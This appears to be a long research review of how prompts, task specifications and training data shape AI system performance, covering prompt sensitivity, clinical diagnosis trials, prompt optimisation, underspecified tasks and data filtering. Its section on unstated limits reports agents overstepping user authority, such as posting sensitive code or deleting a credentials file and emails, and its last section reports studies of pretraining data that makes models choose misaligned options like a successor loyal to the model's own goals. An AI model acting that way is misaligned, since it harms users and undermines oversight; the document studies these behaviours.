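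The better scores could have come from the better model or from the longer prompts. To separate the two, the experimenters replayed the old prompts on the new model. Write $Q(m,p)$ for the average similarity when model $m$ runs the prompts that people wrote for model $p$. Then

$$Q(3,3)-Q(2,2)=\underbrace{Q(3,2)-Q(2,2)}_{\text{model effect}}+\underbrace{Q(3,3)-Q(3,2)}_{\text{prompting effect}}$$

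The model effect was 0.0084, or 51% of the gain, and the prompting effect was 0.0079, or 49%. Participants at every skill level adapted their prompts about equally well, by trial and error within a single session.

It is easy to read too much into "half". The figure describes half of the gain from one upgrade, which is a much smaller thing than half of the quality of the pictures. It also depends on the order of the subtraction. Jahani and colleagues ran the new prompts on the old model too, which gives all four combinations, here as gains over the original DALL-E 2 results:

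| Prompts written for | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

If the prompts change first and the model second, the new prompts add only 0.0020, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the new model adds 0.0144. The prompting share falls from 49% to 12%. Both calculations are valid, but they differ because the detailed prompts helped only once a model could use the detail, so most of the prompting effect depends on changing both the prompts and the model.

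The participants whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote beat the DALL-E 2 group by only 0.0069. Automatic rewriting erased 58% of the gain from the better model (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). GPT-4 often added details or shifted the meaning, which is unsurprising because it had the participant's words but not the target picture, and its task was to improve images in general, whereas the participants wanted one particular image. Jahani and colleagues attribute the loss to this mismatch in aims and don't conclude that automated prompting always backfires.

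These image models are now very old, and the experiment covers only one upgrade. A user today could also give the target picture to a model that accepts images, and would then have to describe much less in words.

### Three ways of asking a law question

Ku (2026) reports the contrary result in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*. The LSAT is the multiple-choice test of reasoning and reading that American law schools use for admissions. Ku gave eight models 1,037 questions from ten past tests, using three different prompts. The minimal prompt asked only for the answer. The structured prompt told the model it was an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and gave it a method for eliminating wrong answers. The constrained prompt told the model to reply with only a single letter.

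Five leading models of 2025 scored between 96.5% and 98.8% under every prompt. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. A small study can miss a real difference, so Ku also ran nine equivalence tests per model to check whether the data ruled out a difference larger than two percentage points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 passed eight, and Kimi K2 Thinking passed five. Two small models that scored around 60% passed none because their answers varied a lot, but neither did reliably better with any one prompt.

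A better prompt can add little when a model already gets 98% right. A worse prompt could still have lowered the score, but asking for only a letter didn't, probably because these are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length whatever the prompt asks for. When Ku switched this reasoning off, GPT-5 fell from 98.8% to 95.5% and Claude Opus 4 from 97.9% to 95.4%. Users of earlier models had to ask for such reasoning with phrases like "let's think step by step". Developers now train models to do it, so people make this contribution before the model is used instead of during use.

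Prompts probably mattered so much for the pictures and so little for the law questions because the two experiments changed different things. In the picture task, only the participant could see the target, so the prompt was the model's only source of information about it. Each of Ku's prompts contained the complete question and all five answers, and only the instructions around them changed. The studies also differ in other ways (images against text, models two years apart, a graded score against right or wrong), and neither varied information and wording separately on the same task. But if this explanation is right, rewording a prompt should not matter as long as it keeps the same information.

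### Rewording a prompt without changing the task

For many models that prediction fails badly. Benchmarks often show a model several solved examples before the real question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separated those examples, trying 30 different ones. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. A Llama model almost nine times larger was no less sensitive to the choice. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", although its average of 69.3% suggests that a few characters caused most of the drop. Naming the separator in the prompt improved scores, in one model by 14.2 points.

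Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an explanation in terms of a model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the network. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, let $\Delta h$ be the difference between them, and let $\pi(y \mid h)$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token $y$. For small differences,

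$$|\Delta \log \pi(y \mid h)| \;\lesssim\; \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|$$

The left side is how much the rewording changes the log probability of the right answer. The first factor on the right measures how strongly that log probability responds to small changes in the hidden state, and the second is the distance between the two prompts. A network that sorted prompts by meaning would shrink this distance from layer to layer, but in Llama 3.2 3B it grew from nearly zero to about 70. The inequality sets only an upper limit, so a large distance doesn't guarantee a large change in log probability. Liu and Chu also forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, and the models became less sensitive to rewording, which is better evidence that the distance matters. However, their largest model had 4 billion parameters, and Ku's results suggest that the long reasoning in larger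 reasoning models may offset much of this sensitivity.

A much larger study covers open-ended requests. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, took 12,000 instructions and had one model write ten variants of each, for 132,000 prompts in all. Some variants were paraphrases, and others had typing errors, a new tone, vaguer wording or irrelevant background. A second model answered every prompt, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with high average scores also had steadier scores across their variants:

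$$\text{mean score} = 93.6 - 1.083 \times \text{standard deviation}, \qquad R^2 = 0.70$$

Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law. The scoring scale nearly guarantees some of the pattern, since scores stop at 100 and an instruction that averages 95 has little room to vary. Easy tasks would also produce it. Their more useful finding is that the steady, high-scoring prompts tended to contain technical terms ("validate function parameters" rather than, say, "check the inputs") and explicit directions about the form of the answer.

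They then built a program that rewrites prompts along these lines, and it cut the variation in scores on coding tasks by 40.7% without lowering the average. One of their examples turns "fix the code" into an instruction to debug it "based on syntax standards". This is narrower than the original request and may be wrong, since the faulty invoice code probably had a rounding mistake and no syntax error. A program that has only the prompt to work from can make it more precise only by guessing, as GPT-4 did with the pictures.

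### What the diagnosis trials compared

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the diagnosis trial that Roitblat cites. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT, and the other half had only their usual reference sources. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from marked the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also gave GPT-4 the cases themselves, three times, and the model alone scored 92%.

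Roitblat objects that the model was not really alone, because it had a prompt the researchers had refined, while the doctors improvised theirs. He concludes that "the differential intelligence was again provided by the prompt writer."

He is right about the prompt, and Goh and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the gap. But their trial compared the doctors with the model using a single researcher-written prompt and did not test that prompt against a plain one, so it can't show how much the wording contributed. The doctors may also have left out parts of the case or rejected a correct diagnosis from the model. The researchers used the same wording for every case, so it contained no clue about any particular patient, and a hospital could write such a prompt once and install it for everyone. The larger human contribution was the case itself, since clinicians had already taken the history,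 examined the patient, ordered the tests and summarised the findings.

Later trials changed different parts of this arrangement. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reused Goh's cases with 70 clinicians but supplied a system prompt that told GPT-4 to make its own diagnosis, compare it with the clinician's and comment on the disagreements. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, against 75% with conventional sources. The model alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), which was not significantly better than either group that used it. So a prompt written by someone else removed most of the gap between clinicians using the model and the model alone. This fits Roitblat's reading, but the clinicians were also told to paste in the entire case, which may have mattered as much as the prompt. The prompt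 also didn't fully control the model. It told the model to analyze the case independently before looking at the clinician's answer, but in the transcripts that answer still appeared to influence the analysis.

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports a German trial that gave students a standard prompt and made them re-enter any case they had not copied in full. Students with GPT-4o named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without it and 71.6% for the model alone. The standard prompt didn't protect students from wrong answers, though. On one of the three cases, the model was right only 17.6% of the time, and the students' accuracy fell from 73.5% before they consulted it to 52.9% afterwards.

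Doctors can also benefit without a ready-made prompt. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 doctors on decisions about treatment and further care, and half of them used GPT-4 through ordinary ChatGPT Plus. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, the doctors using GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. A trial of 58 doctors in Pakistan found a much larger benefit. LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports that those with GPT-4o scored 71% and those without it 43%. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), which appears to be the registration of the same trial, describes a plan to give every participant at least ten hours of training, including lessons in prompting. Because both groups had the training, the trial shows that trained doctors gain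 from the model, but not whether untrained doctors would have gained less.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, still describes Goh's trial as the only randomised one of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, and concludes from it that AI help has not improved such reasoning. The review excluded preprints such as Everett's, and its conclusion looks too pessimistic given the other trials.

Members of the public did much worse than doctors. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. Given the full scenarios, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and people who used a search engine or their own knowledge did better than they did.

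The transcripts show that the loss occurred at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out information. The opening message was incomplete in 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Many users then failed to pick the right condition from the suggestions they received, and this loss was at least as large as the first. Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients did better than the human users, so a developer who tested a medical chatbot only on simulated patients would have missed much of the problem.

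*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya of a system that reads clinicians' notes as they write them and offers advice automatically, so nobody has to write a prompt. Among 9,691 patients at 16 clinics, treatment failed in 2.2% of cases with the system and 2.0% without it, with no significant difference after adjustment. With the system, clinicians kept better notes and more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the system's most serious warnings and judged about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of those cases. The model still depended on clinicians to write the notes it read and to act on its advice.

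### Letting software write the prompt

Where the task comes with a way to score the answers, software can take over the search for good wording. One well-known method is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in 2025. People give it a starting prompt, some example tasks and a scoring rule. It then works as follows:

1. GEPA scores the starting prompt on a set of validation examples and places it in a pool.
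2. It draws a prompt from the pool. A prompt is eligible if it has the best score so far on at least one example, even if its average is mediocre, and prompts that lead on more examples have a better chance. This keeps unusual strategies available that a simple ranking would discard.
3. It runs that prompt on a few training examples and records the model's working, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message.
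4. A language model receives the record and writes a revised prompt.
5. GEPA tries the revision on the same few examples. If the score improves, GEPA tests the new prompt on the validation set and adds it to the pool. Otherwise it throws the revision away.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out, and GEPA returns the prompt with the best average.

Unlike ordinary training, GEPA changes the prompt and leaves the model's parameters fixed. One test used HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from two Wikipedia articles. The starting prompt for the second search was only an instruction to turn the question and a summary of the first results into a query. GEPA replaced this with an explanation that the first search had probably found one of the articles and an instruction to aim the new query at whatever was still missing. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, the score rose from about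 42% to about 62%. On some tasks, GEPA scored up to 20 points higher than reinforcement learning, with up to 35 times fewer attempts.

These are large gains, but the human prompts that GEPA improved on were perfunctory, a sentence or so each. The results don't show that GEPA would beat a prompt that an expert had worked on for a week, but they do show that nobody needs to spend that week if examples and a score are available. A software firm could tune its coding agent's standing instructions this way, using old bugs as the examples and the tests that caught them as the score.

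People still supply the examples, the rule for scoring them and often the feedback. In the HotpotQA runs, the feedback listed the articles the search had not yet found, which was possible only because the dataset's makers had recorded which articles each question needed. The rewriter in the picture experiment received no such feedback. If it had been given the similarity score after every attempt, it could have improved its prompts by trial and error, much as the participants did, but someone would still have had to choose the picture and decide to judge the results by their resemblance to it.

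## Experiments that leave parts of the task unstated

The prompt experiments suggested that a capable model can handle awkward wording if the prompt contains the information it needs. Several research groups have deleted parts of task descriptions to test what happens when that information is missing.

Every description of a task leaves something out, because its author can't foresee every choice and doesn't mention what seems obvious. In software, a description that settled every choice would amount to the program. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals to write the same project brief twice, once for a colleague and once for an AI system. The participants gave the colleague a goal and plenty of freedom, but gave the AI long, step-by-step instructions because they didn't trust it to infer what they meant. One participant still expected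 gaps, and told the AI to check in daily and get in touch whenever it was uncertain.

Suppose the programmer from the earlier example asks the coding agent to add 20% sales tax to invoices and round to the nearest cent. It would be defensible to round each line or only the total. Say a customer buys three items at $1.02 each. If the agent taxes and rounds each line, every item costs $1.22 and the total is $3.66. If it adds the items up first, the $3.06 subtotal becomes $3.672 with tax, which rounds to $3.67.

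The agent can guess the rounding rule, ask the programmer, or look for it in its surroundings, such as in old invoices. Guessing is quick, but the guess may be wrong, and nobody may notice a missing cent for months. Asking settles the matter but interrupts the programmer, who may be asleep. The old invoices might settle it without an interruption. The agent would still rely on people, since someone chose the rounding rule for those invoices, but it would not need anyone during the run.

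### Removing information from the request

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on professional work in 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's output with a professional's without being told which is which. The researchers also tried shorter prompts, on average 42% as long as the originals, which left out details such as where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on these, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. A professional could often have filled such gaps by reading the files or following usual practice in their field, so the result suggests that GPT-5 was poor at working out what the prompt left unstated. But the comparison was harsh, because the human work came from people who knew the whole context.

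In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information more systematically. They sorted it into four kinds: the goal, the constraints (such as a rounding rule), the inputs (such as which file to use) and the context (such as what a firm means by "the team"). They then deleted one or two pieces from tasks that models could already do. The table shows their results for 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of how well agents use outside software tools. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

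| Model | Full description | Information removed | Removed, but the model could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% |

The size of the drop partly reflects how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. In half of the shortened versions, every trial attempt had failed, so the table doesn't show how much an ordinary vague request would lower performance. The differences between kinds of missing information are more useful. Opus 4.5 passed 92% of the tasks that lacked context but only 37% of those that lacked a constraint. Only 12 tasks lacked context, but the contrast makes sense because an agent can often infer what a term means from its surroundings, whereas a threshold or a deadline may exist only in someone's head.

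In further tests with Gemini 3 Flash, vague wording was sometimes worse than leaving the detail out. A phrase such as "the file" often led the agent to confidently pick the wrong file, while deleting the phrase could make it easier to notice that a detail was missing.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 500 software repair tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from open-source projects with tests that check each repair. GPT-4o shortened the reports, removing details such as code snippets and error messages, and the models did worse than with the full reports. The models that were better at programming could recover some of the missing details by reproducing the error. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code at length and tried several repairs.

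Qwen 3 Coder often supplied the missing details from what it had learned in training, and some of its guesses were correct. The reports are public, so the model may have seen these problems before. A correct guess on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can fill gaps in private work.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often reveal what they want over several messages. A user might ask for sales tax to be added to invoices, then mention the 20% rate, and explain the rounding only after seeing a wrong total. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, imitated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one per message. Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 conversations, performance fell by 39% on average.

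By the end of these conversations, the models had received every part of the instruction. To check that splitting the instruction had not itself removed information, the researchers also put all the pieces into a single message, as a list. They attribute much of the drop in performance to early guesses. Models filled the gaps with assumptions, proposed a full solution too soon, and kept relying on it after the user had supplied the correct detail.

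Newer models still have this problem, but it is less severe. When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the drop was 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python programming tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found a smaller loss in a different setting, where models answered questions using retrieved documents. They simulated 1.5 million conversations with ten models, and answer quality fell by 11.7% on average. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points. Llama 3.3 70B scored 5.1 points higher than Gemma when it received each question whole, but the two tied when the questions arrived in pieces.

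Training can reduce the loss further. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained a model to keep a short running summary in place of the whole conversation. The training used only elementary mathematics problems, but the improvement carried over to harder mathematics and to questions about long documents. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method for teaching a model to answer a piecemeal request as it would the complete one, and concludes that training can largely close the gap between the two. However, its simulated users, unlike real ones, never changed their minds or took anything back.

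### Whether questions recover the loss

In the *LHAW* experiment, asking questions let Opus 4.5 recover more than half, but not all, of what it had lost. The results on software repair were more uneven. On tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of attempts and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of attempts and gained nothing, although its 79% success rate without questions was the highest of any model working from the shortened descriptions.

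Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that requiring models to ask questions raised success rates by up to 74% over working from the shortened report without asking any. With questions required, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with the full report, while the older Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. Claude Sonnet 4 typically explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. It asked about four questions per task, compared with six for Qwen 3 Coder, and got nearly as much information.

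Outside an experiment, an agent has to decide for itself whether to ask. Let $p$ be the probability that its best guess is right, $L$ the cost of a wrong result and $c$ the cost of a question. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

Suppose fixing a wrong rounding rule would take an hour and answering a question would take the programmer two minutes. If the agent's guess is right with probability $p = 0.5$, guessing leads to an average of 30 minutes of repair, so the agent should ask. If old invoices raise $p$ to 0.98, the average falls to 1.2 minutes and the agent should carry on. But the agent has to estimate $p$, and if it hasn't noticed the second reading, its estimate will be close to 1.

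Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested this judgement by giving models either a full or a shortened report and letting them ask questions. When the prompt merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked none about 44% of the shortened reports. Strong encouragement cut that to 18%, and the model asked few unnecessary questions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question with any of the prompts. Llama 3.1 70B, given moderate encouragement, asked questions about 95% of the full reports.

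Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested four newer models on 300 software repair and database query tasks, after people had put three to five gaps or contradictions into each task. The models passed 75% to 89% of the tasks when given all the information needed to resolve these, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask for it. Questions from the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, covered 61% of the gaps in the database tasks but only 35% in the software tasks.

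The models' judgement was better than this near-collapse suggests. An agent had to resolve every gap to pass, so one with an 80% chance of spotting each gap would spot all four only 41% of the time. Trinh and colleagues had also discarded any task that models could often pass by guessing. A human expert would have had to ask too, because the missing answers existed only in the benchmark's records. Still, many failures were real errors of judgement. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 rarely noticed that anything was missing, and Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

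Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. When Opus 4.6 had the description of a database task but no access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. A round of questions at the start would therefore have missed most of them. Asking late is also risky, since the agent may already have built on a wrong assumption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) criticises earlier research for assuming that an answer is equally useful at any point in a long task.

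Training and prompts can both change how often an agent asks questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding relevant questions and penalising irrelevant ones. The model asked better questions and passed more tasks, and training on database queries also helped with software repair. Pu and colleagues varied a sentence in Claude Sonnet 4.5's system prompt, which said either that the user was waiting to answer questions or that the user was very busy. The model asked 266 questions in the first condition and 124 in the second, where it also recovered less of its lost performance.

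Trinh and colleagues conclude that there will always be a human in the loop, because some knowledge exists only in people's heads. An agent working for someone does need to learn what that person wants, as a human contractor does, but the person doesn't always have to be present. In the paper's experiment, a language model took the human's role and gave answers that people had written in advance.

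### How much of the task a benchmark specifies

Most well-known benchmarks remove underspecified tasks before testing begins, and SWE-bench Verified is the clearest example. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that software developers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks and flagged 38% for underspecified descriptions and 61% for tests that might reject a correct repair. The final set of 500 excludes tasks with serious problems of either kind. This was a sensible way to measure programming skill, since a model shouldn't fail for not guessing what a report omitted. But scores on the Verified set cover only tasks that people have already checked for clarity, and many real reports would not pass that check.

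Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval has the same limitation because it supplies the full context, whereas in real jobs, figuring out what to work on often takes effort. GDPval also gives the model only one attempt and no client to question, which could make a model that asks good questions look worse than it would be in practice.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on paid freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

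That is a very large improvement in about a year. Clients still supplied the briefs, so the gain can't all be due to clearer instructions from them. However, the scores don't measure whether an agent could do the earlier part of a freelance job, turning a client's vague wish into a brief, or find a project worth doing when nobody had asked for one. A business using the 41.3% to predict its own savings would have to account for the time its staff spend writing briefs of similar quality.

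### Limits that nobody stated

Users usually describe the result they want in more detail than what an agent may do to get it. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a study led from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, Zhang, Li and colleagues tested whether agents stay within the authority a user has given them. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped that authority and developed them into 286 tasks. For each task, they specified the instruction, what counted as finishing, and which actions the user had not authorised.

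In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult an online forum. The agent finds the correct fix, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The researchers wanted to see what agents would do when they were able to overstep, so the software did not block such actions. Every task could be completed without overstepping.

They ran Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of reasoning effort and in three scaffolds, for 6,864 runs in all. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents overstepped about as often in the runs where they completed the task (19.1%), so overstepping was not a sign of incompetence.

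Zhang and colleagues go too far when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them, because they built the tasks from known failures and put some source of pressure into each. But they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others. The figure is better evidence that the problem is common to current models than of how often it happens in ordinary use.

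In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%). One explanation is that developers have trained models to resist attacks and avoid obvious harm, but have paid less attention to the limits of a harmless request. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a related study by Qu and colleagues, in which a coding agent asked to clean up some files deleted the only copy of a production credentials file. Stating the limit doesn't always help, since the agent that deleted emails from a Meta researcher's inbox in February 2026 had an explicit instruction to wait for approval.

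Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, scaffold, reasoning effort and type of work. They did not randomly assign agents to ask, so asking may not have caused the difference, but a causal effect is plausible because the simulated user refused any forbidden action that an agent proposed. Each refusal is also human input during the run, so an agent that stays within its authority by asking gives up some operational autonomy.

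## Experiments that change the training data

Testing a change in the training data requires training another model. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*) trained more than 70 small models to build FineWeb, a public dataset from the company Hugging Face. This took about 80,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. The comparisons are unusually well controlled because the models within each experiment differed only in their training text and in random variation.

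### From web pages to training text

Penedo and colleagues started with 96 snapshots from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. They extracted the readable text from each page's code, blocked adult sites, kept the pages that a program identified as English, and dropped those full of repetition. This left about 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates within each snapshot cut the total to 20 trillion, and simple rules cut it to 15 trillion. One rule drops any page on which 12% or fewer of the lines end with a punctuation mark.

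Intuition about these steps can be badly wrong. The team first removed duplicates across all the snapshots at once, working back from the newest, which deleted up to 90% of the oldest ones. Models trained on the result hardly improved. The researchers then trained one model on the text they had kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text they had removed from it, and the removed text produced the better model. The text they had kept contained more advertisements and lists of keywords, presumably because the pages that recur across snapshots are usually ones that somebody wanted to keep online.

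The punctuation rule came from a more systematic search. Penedo and colleagues computed more than 50 statistics on two sets of pages, one better than the other, and proposed 16 possible rules based on where the sets differed. They then trained models to test the rules and used the results to choose three.

Developers then mix the web text with other sources and may repeat some documents. In small-scale tests, *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, found that repeating the better documents more often worked better than just discarding the worse ones. Training on written demonstrations comes last. For this, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of 2.15 million example conversations made for Olmo 3, followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

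### Choosing examples of good text

A rule about punctuation can't distinguish a good explanation from a bad one, so many pipelines add an automatic quality filter. As *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes, developers choose a small set of documents they consider good and train a classifier to distinguish them from ordinary web text. They then score every page and keep the highest-scoring fraction. The classifier learns whichever features set the chosen documents apart, and those features aren't necessarily related to quality.

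Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of examples matters in *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), a project that fixes the model and the training procedure and lets researchers vary only what they select from a pool of 240 trillion tokens. In one comparison, they trained 7-billion-parameter models and changed only the examples that defined good text for the filter that selected the training data. The CORE score averages results on 22 tasks and is rescaled here so that guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 100.

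| Examples of good text | CORE score |
|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, plus popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations | 41.0 |
| A mix of Wikipedia, web pages and books, similar to the one used for GPT-3 | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages | 34.7 |

About 200,000 examples were used to select which of the pool's billions of pages the model would see, and the best choice of examples led to a score more than six points higher than the worst. Forum posts worked better than Wikipedia as a standard of quality, which few people would have expected. Li and colleagues also found that human ratings of individual documents were of little use for identifying good training data, so although people set the standard, they couldn't tell by reading which standard would work.

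FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb selected using a model's ratings. Penedo and colleagues wrote a scale from 0 to 5 for educational value and had Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages. They trained a second program, which needed much less compute, to imitate those scores, then applied it to all of FineWeb and kept 1.3 trillion tokens. With the same small model and the same amount of training, switching from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, the general knowledge test, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. They had told Llama to favour primary and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't give highly technical pages high scores. FineWeb-Edu has more about history and education than FineWeb, and less about business, entertainment and travel.

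Later work has improved on these filters. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selected documents that resembled the benchmarks themselves, and matched the results of DCLM's filtered data with 55% of the computation and those of unfiltered data with 21%. Selecting for a single benchmark often lowered the scores on others. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) report in *FLUX* that their method matched DCLM's overall score with 34.4% less computation, although it scored almost the same as DCLM on MMLU (32.1% against 32.0%) when both used 60 billion tokens. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) selected a subset of DCLM's data and scored 58.1, compared with 55.6 for a random selection. All this work judges the quality of data by how much it helps models on tests that people chose.

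Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that filtering is mainly a way to save computation. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, applied five standard filters, and trained models of different sizes on the unfiltered text and on each filtered version, repeating the text as often as it helped. The smallest model did better with most of the filters than without filtering. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. Even documents with their words in random order helped the larger models. The strictest filter was at a disadvantage because it left only about 2% of an already small sample, but for the larger models, a filter that kept half the text also did worse than no filtering.

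For a pool the size of DCLM's, Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for a leading training run. So filters will remain useful for some time. If the projection holds, computation could eventually replace human filtering, at least for general skill. It wouldn't replace the human writing in the pool, and Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough false statements would still learn them.

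### Data that changes conduct

A model's knowledge also depends on its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with and without text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The stricter of their two filters removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set. On questions without answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general abilities were unaffected. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of the relevant science. The filtered models resisted this better than models with safeguards added after training.

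However, the filtered models could use the missing information when the prompt supplied it. An agent with a search tool might therefore find information that its developers had removed from the training data.

Companies have also filtered their training data. Anthropic's study *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing text about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons reduced how far a model scored above chance on a test of harmful knowledge by a third. OpenAI said it filtered hazardous biological material from the training data of an openly released model (Fortune, 2025). These filters are imprecise because unwanted passages often appear in harmless documents (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026). Anthropic also warns that some dangerous skills may be too entangled with general knowledge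 for any method to separate them.

Tice and colleagues studied models' inclinations instead of their knowledge. Much of the web's writing about AI describes systems that lie, seek power or resist being shut down, and they tested whether training a model on such writing makes it more likely to act that way. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Each test scenario offered two courses of action. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad option before any training as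 assistants.

| Training text | Scenarios that the invented documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

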